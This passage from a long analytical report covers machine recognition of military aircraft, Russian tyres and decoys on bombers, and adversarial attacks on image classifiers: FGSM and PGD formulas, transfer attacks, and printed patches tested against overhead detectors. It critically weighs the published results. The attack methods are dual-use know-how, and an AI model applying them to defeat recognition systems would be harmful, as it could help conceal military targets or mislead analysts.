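until the aircraft of the other type is farther away by at least the margin. To add a type later, a user stores the features of five example images, and the network needs no retraining. If a new image is too far, on average, from its nearest stored examples, the software reports a novel type.

The test used 16 aircraft types absent from training, 13 with stored examples and three without. The best network reached an F1 score of 0.936 for separating known from novel aircraft, but only about 0.72 on the novel ones alone. The higher figure presumably includes the known aircraft, which were easier and probably more numerous. All the networks performed poorly on the ARJ-21. The researchers attribute this to its similarity to the ATR-72, although the ARJ-21 has jet engines at the tail and the ATR-72 has propellers on the wings.

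The researchers chose the threshold by using five other aircraft types as stand-ins for unknowns, and say it cannot be chosen without such examples. A threshold chosen this way may still not work for other unknown types. One network, SwinV2, separated known from unknown aircraft well on the types used for tuning, but its distances changed on the test types and its F1 score was 0.83.

The paper also equates "known" with friend and "novel" with foe, which would be dangerous in a weapon. The system would treat an airliner with no stored examples as a foe and a Russian bomber with stored examples as a friend.

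### Measuring the aircraft instead

The Chinese researchers who tested YOLO11 proposed a method closer to how a person might use a recognition manual. They marked up to 22 points on each aircraft in MAR20, such as the nose, wingtips and engines, and sorted the 20 types into five groups with similar layouts. They trained a network on 1,331 images to find these points and tested it on the other 2,511. They also added a training penalty for wrong distances between points to discourage impossible shapes.

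The software then rotates and scales the points to match a stored template of each type in the group. It compares the length-to-width ratio, the angles, the proportions of the fuselage and the arrangement of the points. On each measure, the three closest types score 5, 3 and 1, and the software picks the type with the highest total. The researchers report an average gain of more than 3% over ordinary detectors and a recognition time of 2.8 milliseconds per aircraft. They also tried the method on 1,500 image crops from another satellite, Gaofen-7, covering eight aircraft types.

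For the A400M, An-12, An-22 and Il-76, the researchers added templates without training the network on labelled images of these types. They report that the method recognised most of the aircraft correctly, and describe this as a move from closed-set to open-set recognition. The only evidence is one figure with example images, with no accuracy score or number of aircraft tested. Using templates makes it easier to add new types, which is useful for an air force that knows a new aircraft's dimensions but has few pictures of it. However, the method always picks the closest template, so it would misidentify an aircraft without one instead of labelling it "unknown".

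The method also fails to distinguish the KC-135 tanker from the E-3 radar aircraft, because their nearly identical airframes give almost the same pattern of points. The researchers therefore added a rule that white wings suggest an E-3, but new paint would defeat it. Size would be a better clue, since the E-3 is about five metres longer, but MAR20 doesn't include the information needed to convert pixels into metres.

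Hiding a small part of an aircraft made little difference, but the network could no longer place the points reliably when a whole component was covered. MAR20 contains almost no partly covered aircraft, although Russia parked bombers with objects on their wings in 2023.

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base, showed strange coverings on some aircraft, which sharper images revealed to be tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on the fuselage. On some of the Tu-95s, the tyres extended along the wings. Later pictures showed tyres on other types, including an Su-34 combat jet.

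The images don't show what the tyres were for. The War Zone inferred from the timing that they were meant to confuse Ukraine's Neptune anti-ship missile, which had just been adapted to hit targets on land. Drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly before then, with no sign of tyres. A Ukrainian official told the site that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses an infrared camera to look for a match with a stored image. Missiles of this kind generally abort if they find no match, so tyres that break up the aircraft's infrared outline could save it. Some observers thought the tyres were meant as physical protection, and the site did not rule out other purposes.

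In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of military AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In the quoted remarks she cites no evidence of Russian intentions and gives no test results, although The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents them as confirmation of its theory. She was arguing that soldiers should be able to label new images and retrain a model quickly, because if that takes six months, the other side can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

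Moore was speaking about computer vision models, whereas The War Zone's theory concerns missiles that match a stored image, so tyres might defeat one and not the other. A network trained on thousands of varied images may tolerate some clutter on the wings, especially if its developers add pictures of aircraft with tyres to the training data. A missile whose only stored picture shows a bomber without tyres may be easier to confuse.

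An "unknown" result gives an analyst a useful reason to look more closely, but an autonomous weapon that attacks only confirmed targets would leave the aircraft alone. A disguise can therefore protect a Tu-95 from such a weapon by making it unfamiliar to the system, even if it doesn't look like anything else.

### Painted outlines and dummy aircraft

Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the ground at Engels-2. The War Zone says they were probably meant to draw missiles away from real bombers by causing a false detection rather than a missed one. A painted outline can have the right shape and size from directly above, but it casts no shadow, and it should be much less convincing in infrared or radar images.

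Dummy aircraft can imitate height and shadow as well. The War Zone mentions that Ukraine and Russia have both used physical decoys in the war, Ukraine more than Russia. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough, because a decoy must also imitate the aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it.

The War Zone called the tyres' effectiveness "unknown" in 2023, and there still seems to be no public test of the tyres, the outlines or the dummies against a recogniser. Researchers could test the tyres fairly simply by photographing the same aircraft with and without them, using the same camera, angles and light, and counting how often each recogniser missed or misnamed it. The tyres also have drawbacks, since crews must remove them before each flight and they would feed a fire.

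On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit several aircraft, including bombers with tyres on their wings. The tyres didn't give those bombers enough physical protection, but the hits don't show whether tyres confuse recognition systems. The drones' human pilots could easily recognise a bomber covered in tyres, and a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need to recognise it. If some drones did carry a trained network, its developers could have trained it on pictures of covered bombers, which had been public since 2023. A fair comparison would also need the number of drones that attacked covered and uncovered aircraft, and how many in each group missed, but the published totals don't include these figures.

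## How can a tiny computed change to an image alter the answer?

Tyres on the wings change what a camera records. An attacker who can edit the picture afterwards can use a program to raise some pixel values and lower others, each by too little for anyone to see, and change a classifier's answer from "Tu-95" to "An-12". Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a network give a wrong answer.

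### How small changes add up

The simplest possible classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here z is the score for "Tu-95", and each x is a brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants the lowest possible score. They should lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each change takes ε times the size of the weight off the score, so the total fall is

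ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A 224-by-224 colour crop has 150,528 values, so if the average absolute weight is 0.001, the absolute weights add up to about 150.5. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a shift of two levels is ε = 2/255, or about 0.008. This shift lowers the score by 150.5 × 2/255, or about 1.2, although nobody can see the difference between, for example, level 120 and level 122.

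That is enough to change the answer in the earlier softmax example, where the Tu-95 scored 3, the An-12 scored 2 and the Tu-22M3 scored 0. The Tu-95's score drops to 1.8. If the other two scores stay the same, its share falls from 70.5% to 41.9% and the An-12 leads with 51.2%. An attacker could do better by choosing changes that also raise the An-12's score.

Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because some of its changes raise the score while others lower it. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, random shifts of two levels typically move the score by about 0.003. The attack moves it 388 times as far, and 388 is the square root of 150,528. A classifier can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail when an attacker changes the pixels by no more than the noise does.

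### From a weighted sum to a deep network

Over a very small change to the image, a deep network often behaves much like a weighted sum. The gradient supplies the weights of that approximate sum. For each pixel value, it gives how fast the network's error would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's own weights, while an attacker leaves those weights unchanged and uses it to adjust the image.

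The usual measure of error, the loss, is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the share that softmax gives to the correct type y. The loss is 0.35 when that share is 70.5%, and 3.0 when it is 5%. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises the loss in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and "sign" replaces each of its numbers with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number is 0). This is the attack on the weighted sum again, with the gradient in place of the fixed weights.

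Because the gradient changes as the image changes, one large step can overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, write it essentially as

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj moves any value that has strayed too far back to the limit. The attack starts from a random point within the limit. With a limit of 16 levels and steps of one level, for example, a pixel with an original value of 120 can climb to 136, and further upward steps have no effect.

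Under this limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Some researchers instead limit the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest barely change. Researchers write ε either as a number of levels or as a fraction of 255, so "ε = 16" usually means 16/255, which is eight times as large as 2/255.

Large modern networks can fail at much smaller limits. OpenAI trained one such network, CLIP, on about 400 million captioned pictures. In *FPT-Noise* (2025), ten steps of PGD with a limit of one level cut CLIP's accuracy on small everyday photographs from 85.12% to 0.74%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that a stronger attack with a limit of two levels left an undefended CLIP with at most 0.08% accuracy on each of 14 image collections.

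An attack can also fail because of rounding error rather than because the network is robust. Suppose the correct type's score is 20 points higher than any other. Its softmax share is then so close to 100% that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Part of the gradient becomes zero, and PGD no longer has a reliable direction to follow, even though a successful change may exist. Yu and colleagues counter this by rescaling the scores according to the size of the lead before calculating the loss. They describe AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, as the standard test because single attacks often make networks look more robust than they are.

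### What the attacker wants and knows

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. An untargeted attack might be enough to keep a Tu-95 from being identified, but making a row of bombers pass for airliners requires a targeted attack, which is usually harder.

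Calculating the gradient requires the network's design and weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this information and has two main options. One is to send the network many images and learn from its answers. The other is to attack a substitute network and hope that the altered image transfers, meaning that it also fools the real one.

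An attack that learns from a classifier's answers can take thousands of attempts. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and cats. They used a generative network that turns a class name and a list of 80 numbers into a new picture. Their program started with 100 random lists and, over 400 generations, combined and altered those whose pictures confused the classifier. The search worked best when it favoured pictures for which the classifier's top two shares were nearly equal and the share of the true class was low.

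The classifier was 94.4% accurate in preliminary tests, but it mislabelled 75% of the pictures that this search produced. Airplanes were the easiest class to attack. The classifier called 31% of the misclassified airplanes cats and 25% birds, but only 6% ships and 0.1% cars. With a simpler rule that only lowered the top share, cats and birds together made up 62% of the errors. The bird errors may occur because a bird against the sky looks a little like an airplane in so few pixels, but the cat errors are harder to explain.

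These pictures were newly generated rather than slightly altered photographs, so the 75% figure doesn't measure the effect of invisible alterations. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also state that people could classify every picture correctly, but they describe no test with viewers, and the two searches produced about eight million pictures. The experiment does show that an attacker can find errors without a gradient, but each run needed roughly 13,000 pictures, and the owner of a military recogniser would probably notice that many queries.

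### Results on aircraft images

A transfer attack sends no queries. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, tested one on the 20 aircraft types of MTARSI, the satellite collection with the many wrong labels. They trained six classifiers and attacked only the test images that all six had named correctly, so accuracy before the attack was 100% by design. The limit was 16 levels. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after attacks computed on a ResNet-50 network:

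| Attacked network | Plain PGD | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself (white-box) | 33.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 88.5 | 0.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.3 | 0.8 |
| VGG-16 | 95.1 | 4.8 |
| VGG-19 | 95.0 | 6.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 92.7 | 39.1 |

Plain PGD transfers poorly to other networks because it exploits quirks of the network used to compute the changes. Liu and colleagues made their changes less specific by averaging the gradient over 25 altered copies of each image. For each copy, they rotated, scaled, cropped or otherwise changed the image and blended a random rectangle of it equally with another image. They also lowered the correct type's score directly, which avoids the rounding problem in softmax, and penalised fine-grained noise. Changes computed on ResNet-34 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 47% of the images without that penalty and 75% with a strong one, so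 much of the fine noise probably worked only against ResNet-34.

Transfer is not symmetrical. When Liu and colleagues used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the substitute, their method fooled the other five networks on only 12% to 24% of the images. An attacker who doesn't know which network the other side uses can't be sure of choosing a good substitute. The comparison with PGD may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since the PGD figures come from an earlier paper. A white-box attack of this size would normally leave almost no images correctly classified, rather than 33.4% of them.

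Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, managed without any aircraft pictures. They took a public network trained on ImageNet and trained a second network, the generator, to alter ImageNet pictures. Its training goal was to make the public network's intermediate features for the altered picture as different as possible from those for the original. They measured this with the cosine similarity,

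cos(f, f′) = (f · f′) / (|f| × |f′|)

which is 1 when two lists of features have the same proportions and falls as they diverge. The finished generator alters any new picture in one pass.

They then applied it to spotter photographs from FGVC-Aircraft, with a limit of ten levels, and tested three classifiers that it had never been trained against. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last two columns differ in the public network that the attackers used:

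| Classifier's basic design | No attack | Plain PGD | Generator, DenseNet-169 | Generator, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| SENet154 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 13.6 | 47.9 |
| SE-ResNet101 | 91.9 | 81.2 | 14.6 | 40.8 |

The 3.9% figure comes from the pairing of networks most favourable to the attacker, but even the less favourable pairings cut accuracy by roughly half or more. All the attacks in both tables were untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counted as a success, even mistaking a Boeing 737-300 for a 737-400. Neither paper shows that a bomber would pass for an airliner. The papers allowed changes up to five and eight times as large as the two-level shift in the first example, and changes of that size may be visible as a faint texture on smooth concrete or clear sky.

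Most of the radar evidence concerns the ten military vehicles in the MSTAR dataset, not aircraft. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports average success rates of 69.75% for FGSM and 72.95% for PGD in white-box attacks on eight radar classifiers. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports that attacks computed on one radar classifier and applied to another had average success rates of 68.82% against vision transformers and 67.14% against convolutional networks. Shaya found that networks can recognise most MSTAR vehicles from the background alone. A digital attack may alter the background as well as the vehicle, so some of this success may come from changing pixels that show only grass and soil.

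### Why are networks vulnerable at all?

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who introduced FGSM, proposed in 2015 that the main cause is local linearity. If a network behaves like a weighted sum over small changes, thousands of tiny shifts must add up, however deep the network is. The best evidence is that FGSM works, because it relies on a single straight-line estimate that would be useless if the network's scores bent sharply within the limit.

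In the radar results, one step did nearly as well as many, which appears to support this, but the iterated attack may have been weak. FGSM beat PGD on three of the eight classifiers, and a well-tuned PGD should almost never lose to a single step. Linearity also doesn't explain why separate networks should share a harmful direction, only why one exists.

Another explanation is that the changes alter patterns that help to predict the class but that people don't use. A faint texture might be more common in pictures of one type of aircraft, and training reinforces any feature that improves accuracy. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested this idea in 2019 on CIFAR-10. They altered each training picture slightly until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person nearly all the labels were wrong.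 Yet a new network trained only on these pictures scored about 63% on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, where guessing would give 10%. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

This explanation accounts well for transfer. Networks that learn from similar pictures pick up similar features, so a change that damages a feature in one network damages it in the others. *TAN*, a paper on radar images, likewise suggests that networks doing the same task may share weaknesses. The attack by Zhang and colleagues transferred even though the substitute and the aircraft classifiers did different tasks. But aircraft classifiers usually start from ImageNet training too, so these classifiers probably still shared many features with the substitute.

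*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single pattern that fools CLIP models when added to many different pictures. It fooled them on an average of 69.2% of test images when the researchers computed it with ImageNet pictures, and 65.4% when they used a different collection. Changing the substitute networks affected the success rate more than changing the pictures did. The weakness therefore seems to lie in what the networks have learned rather than in the particular images under attack.

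Too little training data may also contribute. Suppose 150,528 weights should be zero because their pixels carry no information, but training on a few pictures leaves each at 0.0005 or −0.0005 by chance. On ordinary images these errors mostly cancel. If the pixel values vary independently by about 0.25, the errors shift the score by only about 0.05, which would hardly affect accuracy. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to two levels can make all the errors add up, shifting the score by 0.59. Training on more pictures would shrink the errors, but a developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary images would see no need to do so.

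Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues made a similar argument precise in 2018 using a simplified mathematical model. In the model, one example is enough to classify ordinary inputs well, but the number needed to resist attacks grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks resisted them much better on their training images than on new ones, as one would expect from a shortage of data.

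Aircraft classifiers could be especially vulnerable to these changes because FGVC-Aircraft has so few training images per variant. But a large training set isn't enough to prevent the problem, since CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and its accuracy still collapsed. The mathematical result concerns how many examples even the best training method would need to produce a robust classifier, and ordinary training doesn't aim for robustness.

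The three explanations are compatible. The predictive features that people overlook could respond almost linearly to small changes, and training on few pictures could also add harmful weights. Only the overlooked features directly explain why a network can learn real classes from pictures that look mislabelled. I would rely most on that experiment when considering transfer, although nobody appears to have repeated it with aircraft.

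### Getting at the pixels

All the attacks in this section assume that someone can change the image after the sensor records it and before the network processes it. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) points out that, for radar, this means breaking into the radar system, which it calls "hardly feasible". The same objection applies to a camera wired directly to a processor inside a drone or an airliner, and an intruder with access to either system could probably switch the recogniser off.

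Access is more realistic when images pass through several systems. A satellite picture may travel from a ground station to a commercial supplier, an archive and a processing service before an analyst's software opens it, and an insider or a hacker could alter it at any of these points. Access is easiest when the attacker supplies the picture, for example by posting a photograph of an airfield online for the other side's software to collect. The change must then survive resizing and compression, which can remove small adjustments. The attacker may not need much time, because a trained generator computes the change in one pass per picture and a universal pattern needs no new calculation.

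Someone who controls the picture could also paint out the bombers or send last month's image, but an adversarial example leaves no obvious trace. It would be most useful where software decides which of thousands of pictures a person will look at. If the software missed a Tu-95, the picture would never reach the analyst who could recognise the aircraft at a glance.

An attack is harder when a classifier receives several images of the same place over time, because the change has to work on different days. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) studied such classifiers for satellite images. Its experiments were purely digital but designed around the problems a real attacker would face. An attacker without access to the image files must alter the scene itself, with printed patterns for a camera or metal reflectors for a radar. *Realistic Scatterer Based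 Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) tested the reflectors only in simulation.

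## Do printed patches work against real aircraft and vehicles?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to mislead a detector when placed on or near an aircraft. A digital attack changes every pixel slightly, but a patch can change a small area by any amount, so it is usually garish and easy for a person to see. In simulations, patches have hidden most parked aircraft from an older detector. The two best-documented trials with printed patches used cars and a Jeep rather than aircraft, and one largely succeeded while the other failed completely.

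### What changes between the screen and the airfield

In a digital attack, the network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. Printing can alter the pattern's colours, because a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Sun, shade and glare then change its brightness, a slanting view squashes it, and haze and the camera blur its fine detail.

In overhead images, distance matters most because it determines how many pixels the pattern covers. A patch a tenth as wide as a Tu-95's 50-metre wingspan measures five metres, or about 17 pixels in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel. On a fighter with a ten-metre wingspan, a patch of the same proportion is about three pixels wide, too few to hold much of a pattern. Colour detail suffers even more, because WorldView-3's colour pixels are larger and the five-metre patch would be only about four of them wide.

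Researchers try to allow for these effects by simulating changes in size, angle and light while computing the pattern, and by favouring smooth transitions and printable colours. Whether this works depends on how well the simulated changes match real ones.

### Simulated patches on parked aircraft

The idea of hiding aircraft with patches comes from a Dutch team that included researchers from the institute TNO and the defence ministry. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* that nets are a slow and imperfect way to cover something as large as an aeroplane. Hiding it from the software that selects images for an operator may be enough.

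Researchers pasted patches onto aircraft in DOTA, a public collection of overhead images, and ran YOLOv2, an early single-pass detector. They counted its detections on the unaltered images as correct, so its average precision (AP) started at 100%. A patch with a tenth of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box, or 1% of its area, cut AP to 37.8%, while a random pattern of the same size cut it only to 94.0%. A patch twice as wide cut AP to 5.6%, but a random pattern of that size cut it to 52.3%. About half of the larger patch's effect therefore came from covering part of the aircraft.

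A separate patch of the larger size, computed for use beside the aircraft, was much weaker. It left the AP at 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for a random pattern. Making the small patch less colourful, and so less noticeable to people, also removed much of its effect.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, computed a single pattern for each of three image collections and scaled it to fit every aircraft. The average precision (AP) of YOLOv3 fell from 93.1% to 44.9% on DOTA, from 88.1% to 64.2% on NWPU VHR-10 and from 92.0% to 71.8% on RSOD. The patterns also lowered AP by an average of 23.8 percentage points for YOLOv5 and 19.0 for Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues compared their patches with two older attacks rather than with random patterns, so these drops include the effect of covering the aircraft.

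A broader test followed a year later. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, attacked ten detectors, again counting detections on unaltered images as 100%. These are the AP scores, in per cent, for six of them, each attacked with a patch computed for that detector:

| Detector | Random pattern on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft |
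|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an AP drop of up to 87.86%, is the gap between the random pattern and the patch for YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO version tested. The gap is 23 points for YOLOv5x and 15 points for the Swin Transformer. An attacker who prepared for the wrong detector would achieve even less, since the patch computed for YOLOv2 left the Swin Transformer's AP at 86.0%, only three points below its AP with the random pattern.

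Patches beside the aircraft worked better than patches on it against the two newest detector designs. This would be convenient for a ground crew, who could leave the aircraft uncovered. But Lian and colleagues did not test a random pattern beside the aircraft, because it would not cover any part of the aircraft. In the car study described below, random strips around a car lowered the detector's scores, so some of the effect of patches beside an aircraft may not depend on the computed pattern.

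Lian and colleagues also report success in "proportionally scaled" physical experiments, which presumably means scale models. A scale model can reproduce the number of pixels that an aircraft covers, but not the effects of hundreds of metres of haze or of wind on a ten-metre printed sheet. *CBA* (2023), short for contextual background attack, extends the idea by placing the pattern in the aircraft's surroundings. It notes that most earlier attacks on aerial detection had concentrated on digital images.

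The detectors in these studies date from about 2021 or earlier, and several generations have followed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a current detector would respond.

### Printed patches on cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported the first detailed trial of printed patches seen from above. They filmed real cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The detector was YOLOv3, trained on overhead pictures of cars. One patch design was a sheet on the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long.

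YOLOv3 gives each box an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether it contains any object at all, and Du and colleagues designed three measures around it. For digital tests, where the same image is available with and without the patch, they use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR):

AORR = average of (s − s′) / s

where s is a car's score without the patch and s′ its score with it. Two films of a real street never match frame by frame, so for printed patches they use the objectness score ratio (OSR):

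OSR = average score with the patch / average score without it

If a patch lowers a car's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the AORR is 67% and the OSR is 0.33. A strong attack has a high AORR and a low OSR. The third measure, the normalised detection rate, is the share of frames in which the score reaches a chosen threshold with the patch, divided by the same share without the patch.

These are the OSRs for the printed patches:

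| Place | Car | Conditions | Roof patch | Strips around car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Side street | Grey | Parked, shade | 0.255 | – |
| Side street | Grey | Moving | 0.343 | – |
| Side street | White | Parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Side street | White | Parked, shade | 0.197 | – |
| Side street | White | Moving | 0.286 | – |
| Car park | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.509 | – |
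| Car park | White | Parked, sun | 0.746 | – |
| Car park | Blue | Parked, shade | 0.208 | – |

The roof patch clearly worked in the side street, even on moving cars, but the car park results are weaker. Cars there typically scored above 0.9 without a patch, so an OSR of 0.746 implies an average score of about 0.67 for the white car. A detector with the common threshold of 0.5 would still report that car in a typical frame.

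Du and colleagues tested a random pattern digitally but didn't print one. It lowered the scores by 29% in the side street and by 51% in the car park. The printed roof patches lowered them by 66% to 80% in the side street, so the computed pattern almost certainly mattered there. In the car park, the printed patch lowered the grey car's score by 49%, and a printed random pattern might have lowered it as much.

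The conditions also favoured the attackers, who knew the detector's weights and computed the patches from hundreds of pictures of the same two places, taken from the same heights.

### A second look at the car data in 2026

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) again examines which arrangement works best. Its physical results come from Du and colleagues' earlier trial. The table cites their work, and its values and numbers of video frames match theirs. The new evidence comes from digital tests, which include a third arrangement with strips on only two sides of the car.

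They compared random patterns, patches computed with simulated changes of size, angle and light, and patches computed with added weather effects such as fog, rain and snow. The table gives the AORR, where higher means a stronger attack, and the detector's mAP, where lower means a stronger attack. Both are in per cent, for test images without added weather:

| Arrangement | Pattern | AORR | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
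| No patch | – | – | 56.2 |
| Roof | Random | 29.1 | 20.0 |
| Roof | Computed | 72.6 | 6.0 |
| Roof | Computed with weather | 53.8 | 4.1 |
| Three strips | Random | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| Three strips | Computed | 85.5 | 7.5 |
| Three strips | Computed with weather | 79.4 | 4.9 |
| Two strips | Random | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Two strips | Computed | 67.4 | 10.9 |
| Two strips | Computed with weather | 66.5 | 5.5 |

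The three strips had the best AORR of the digital arrangements. When the patches were printed, the roof sheet did better in both direct comparisons, with an OSR of 0.251 against the strips' 0.429 on the grey car and 0.285 against 0.748 on the white one. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors or a change of viewpoint can disrupt them, whereas a roof patch stays aligned with the car and moves with it. This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from two parked cars in sunlight.

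The digital and physical results don't necessarily conflict, because the roof patch also slightly outperformed the strips in the digital test when measured by mAP.

Woo and Lee also conclude that adding weather effects doesn't help an attacker. The AORR results agree with this in all three arrangements, but the mAP results suggest the opposite in all three. The two can disagree because AORR measures how far the cars' scores fall, while mAP depends on whether correct boxes still rank above false ones. Together, the results suggest that weather effects do not reliably help. Du and colleagues never printed a patch computed with weather effects.

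In Woo and Lee's results, a random sheet on the roof cut the mAP by 36 points, and the computed one cut it by 50. They attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the computed patterns, but for roof patches, simply covering the roof seems to have caused most of it.

### The desert trial

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep in California's Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The 22 videos include bright sun, glare, dust and trees that partly hid the vehicle.

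The researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further, one each on satellite images, aerial pictures of cars, and drone pictures of a Humvee, an American military vehicle. They computed a small and a large patch for each version.

The patches worked when they were added to images digitally. For the network trained on Humvee pictures, the small patch cut the mean average precision (mAP) from 71% to 14% and the large one cut it to 2%, while random patterns left it at 71%. But the average recall over several overlap thresholds only fell from 77% to about 74%, so the patches mostly produced false alarms instead of hiding the Humvee. For the network trained on aerial pictures of cars, the large patch did hide the targets, cutting the average recall from 62% to 1%.

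The team then printed patches on several kinds of paper and on fabric, the largest about 1.2 metres square. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The patches were meant to make the detector see false objects in the printed pattern and miss real objects nearby. The researchers could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". In two of the example frames, the detector drew a box around the Jeep and labelled it as a type of truck, even though the patch was plainly visible on its roof.

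Two checks make it less likely that a simple mistake explains the printed patches' poor performance. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches caused false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the pattern. Patches inserted digitally into the desert images also worked, so the desert setting itself didn't stop them from working.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect the main problem was scale. In the satellite images used to compute one of the patches, its 160 pixels covered 48 metres on the ground, nearly the wingspan of a Tu-95. The printed version was about 40 times smaller in each direction. The drone flew far lower than a satellite, but that presumably offset only part of the difference. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. The team computed one patch with random changes of size between half and double,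 but it did no better in the desert.

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the trial. They tried only one attack method and, except for that one patch, left out the simulated changes meant to prepare the patches for the real world. The detectors also performed poorly. The version trained on satellite images had an mAP of 5% on its own test images, compared with 28% for the winner of a public competition on that dataset. The team judged the physical results by looking at frames, without calculating a score.

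### Why did one trial succeed and the other fail?

Du and colleagues computed their patches from pictures of the test sites, at the right height and roughly the right size, and aimed only to lower the detector's score for the targeted car. Hartnett and colleagues computed theirs from existing image collections, filmed the printed patches from two to three times the height, and used an attack designed to disrupt the detector's output as a whole. The two results are therefore compatible. A printed patch can work when its maker knows the detector, the place and the camera height, but it can fail completely when the scale and setting change, as the desert trial showed.

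An air force hiding aircraft at its own base would have some of these advantages. It can photograph the base from above, and the resolution of commercial satellites is public. But it usually won't know which detector the other side uses, or when the other side retrains or replaces it. A drone's height can also change within one flight.

### Are patches an alternative to camouflage nets?

Adhikari and colleagues call patches "a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage activities". They based this claim on simulations and on earlier success in hiding people from detectors, and had not tested a printed patch on an aircraft. They are right that a patch needs far less material than a camouflage net and that one pattern can serve many types of aircraft.

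Hartnett and colleagues disagree, writing that the real-world threat "may be overstated". They argue that a patch should count as a serious threat only if it works at least as well as cheap, familiar tricks such as ordinary camouflage or decoys. No study cited here compares a patch with a camouflage net or with the tyres that Russia put on its bombers. The closest substitute for a net is the random pattern, which Adhikari and colleagues liken to one, and it reduced the detectors' accuracy by a surprising amount.

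A patch also protects against much less than a net does. It is meant to fool software that analyses ordinary images, and an analyst who opens the picture will see an aircraft with a bright square on it. Printed colours don't show up in radar images and would mostly disappear in infrared ones. The bright square may give the aircraft away if the other side trains software to look for such patterns.

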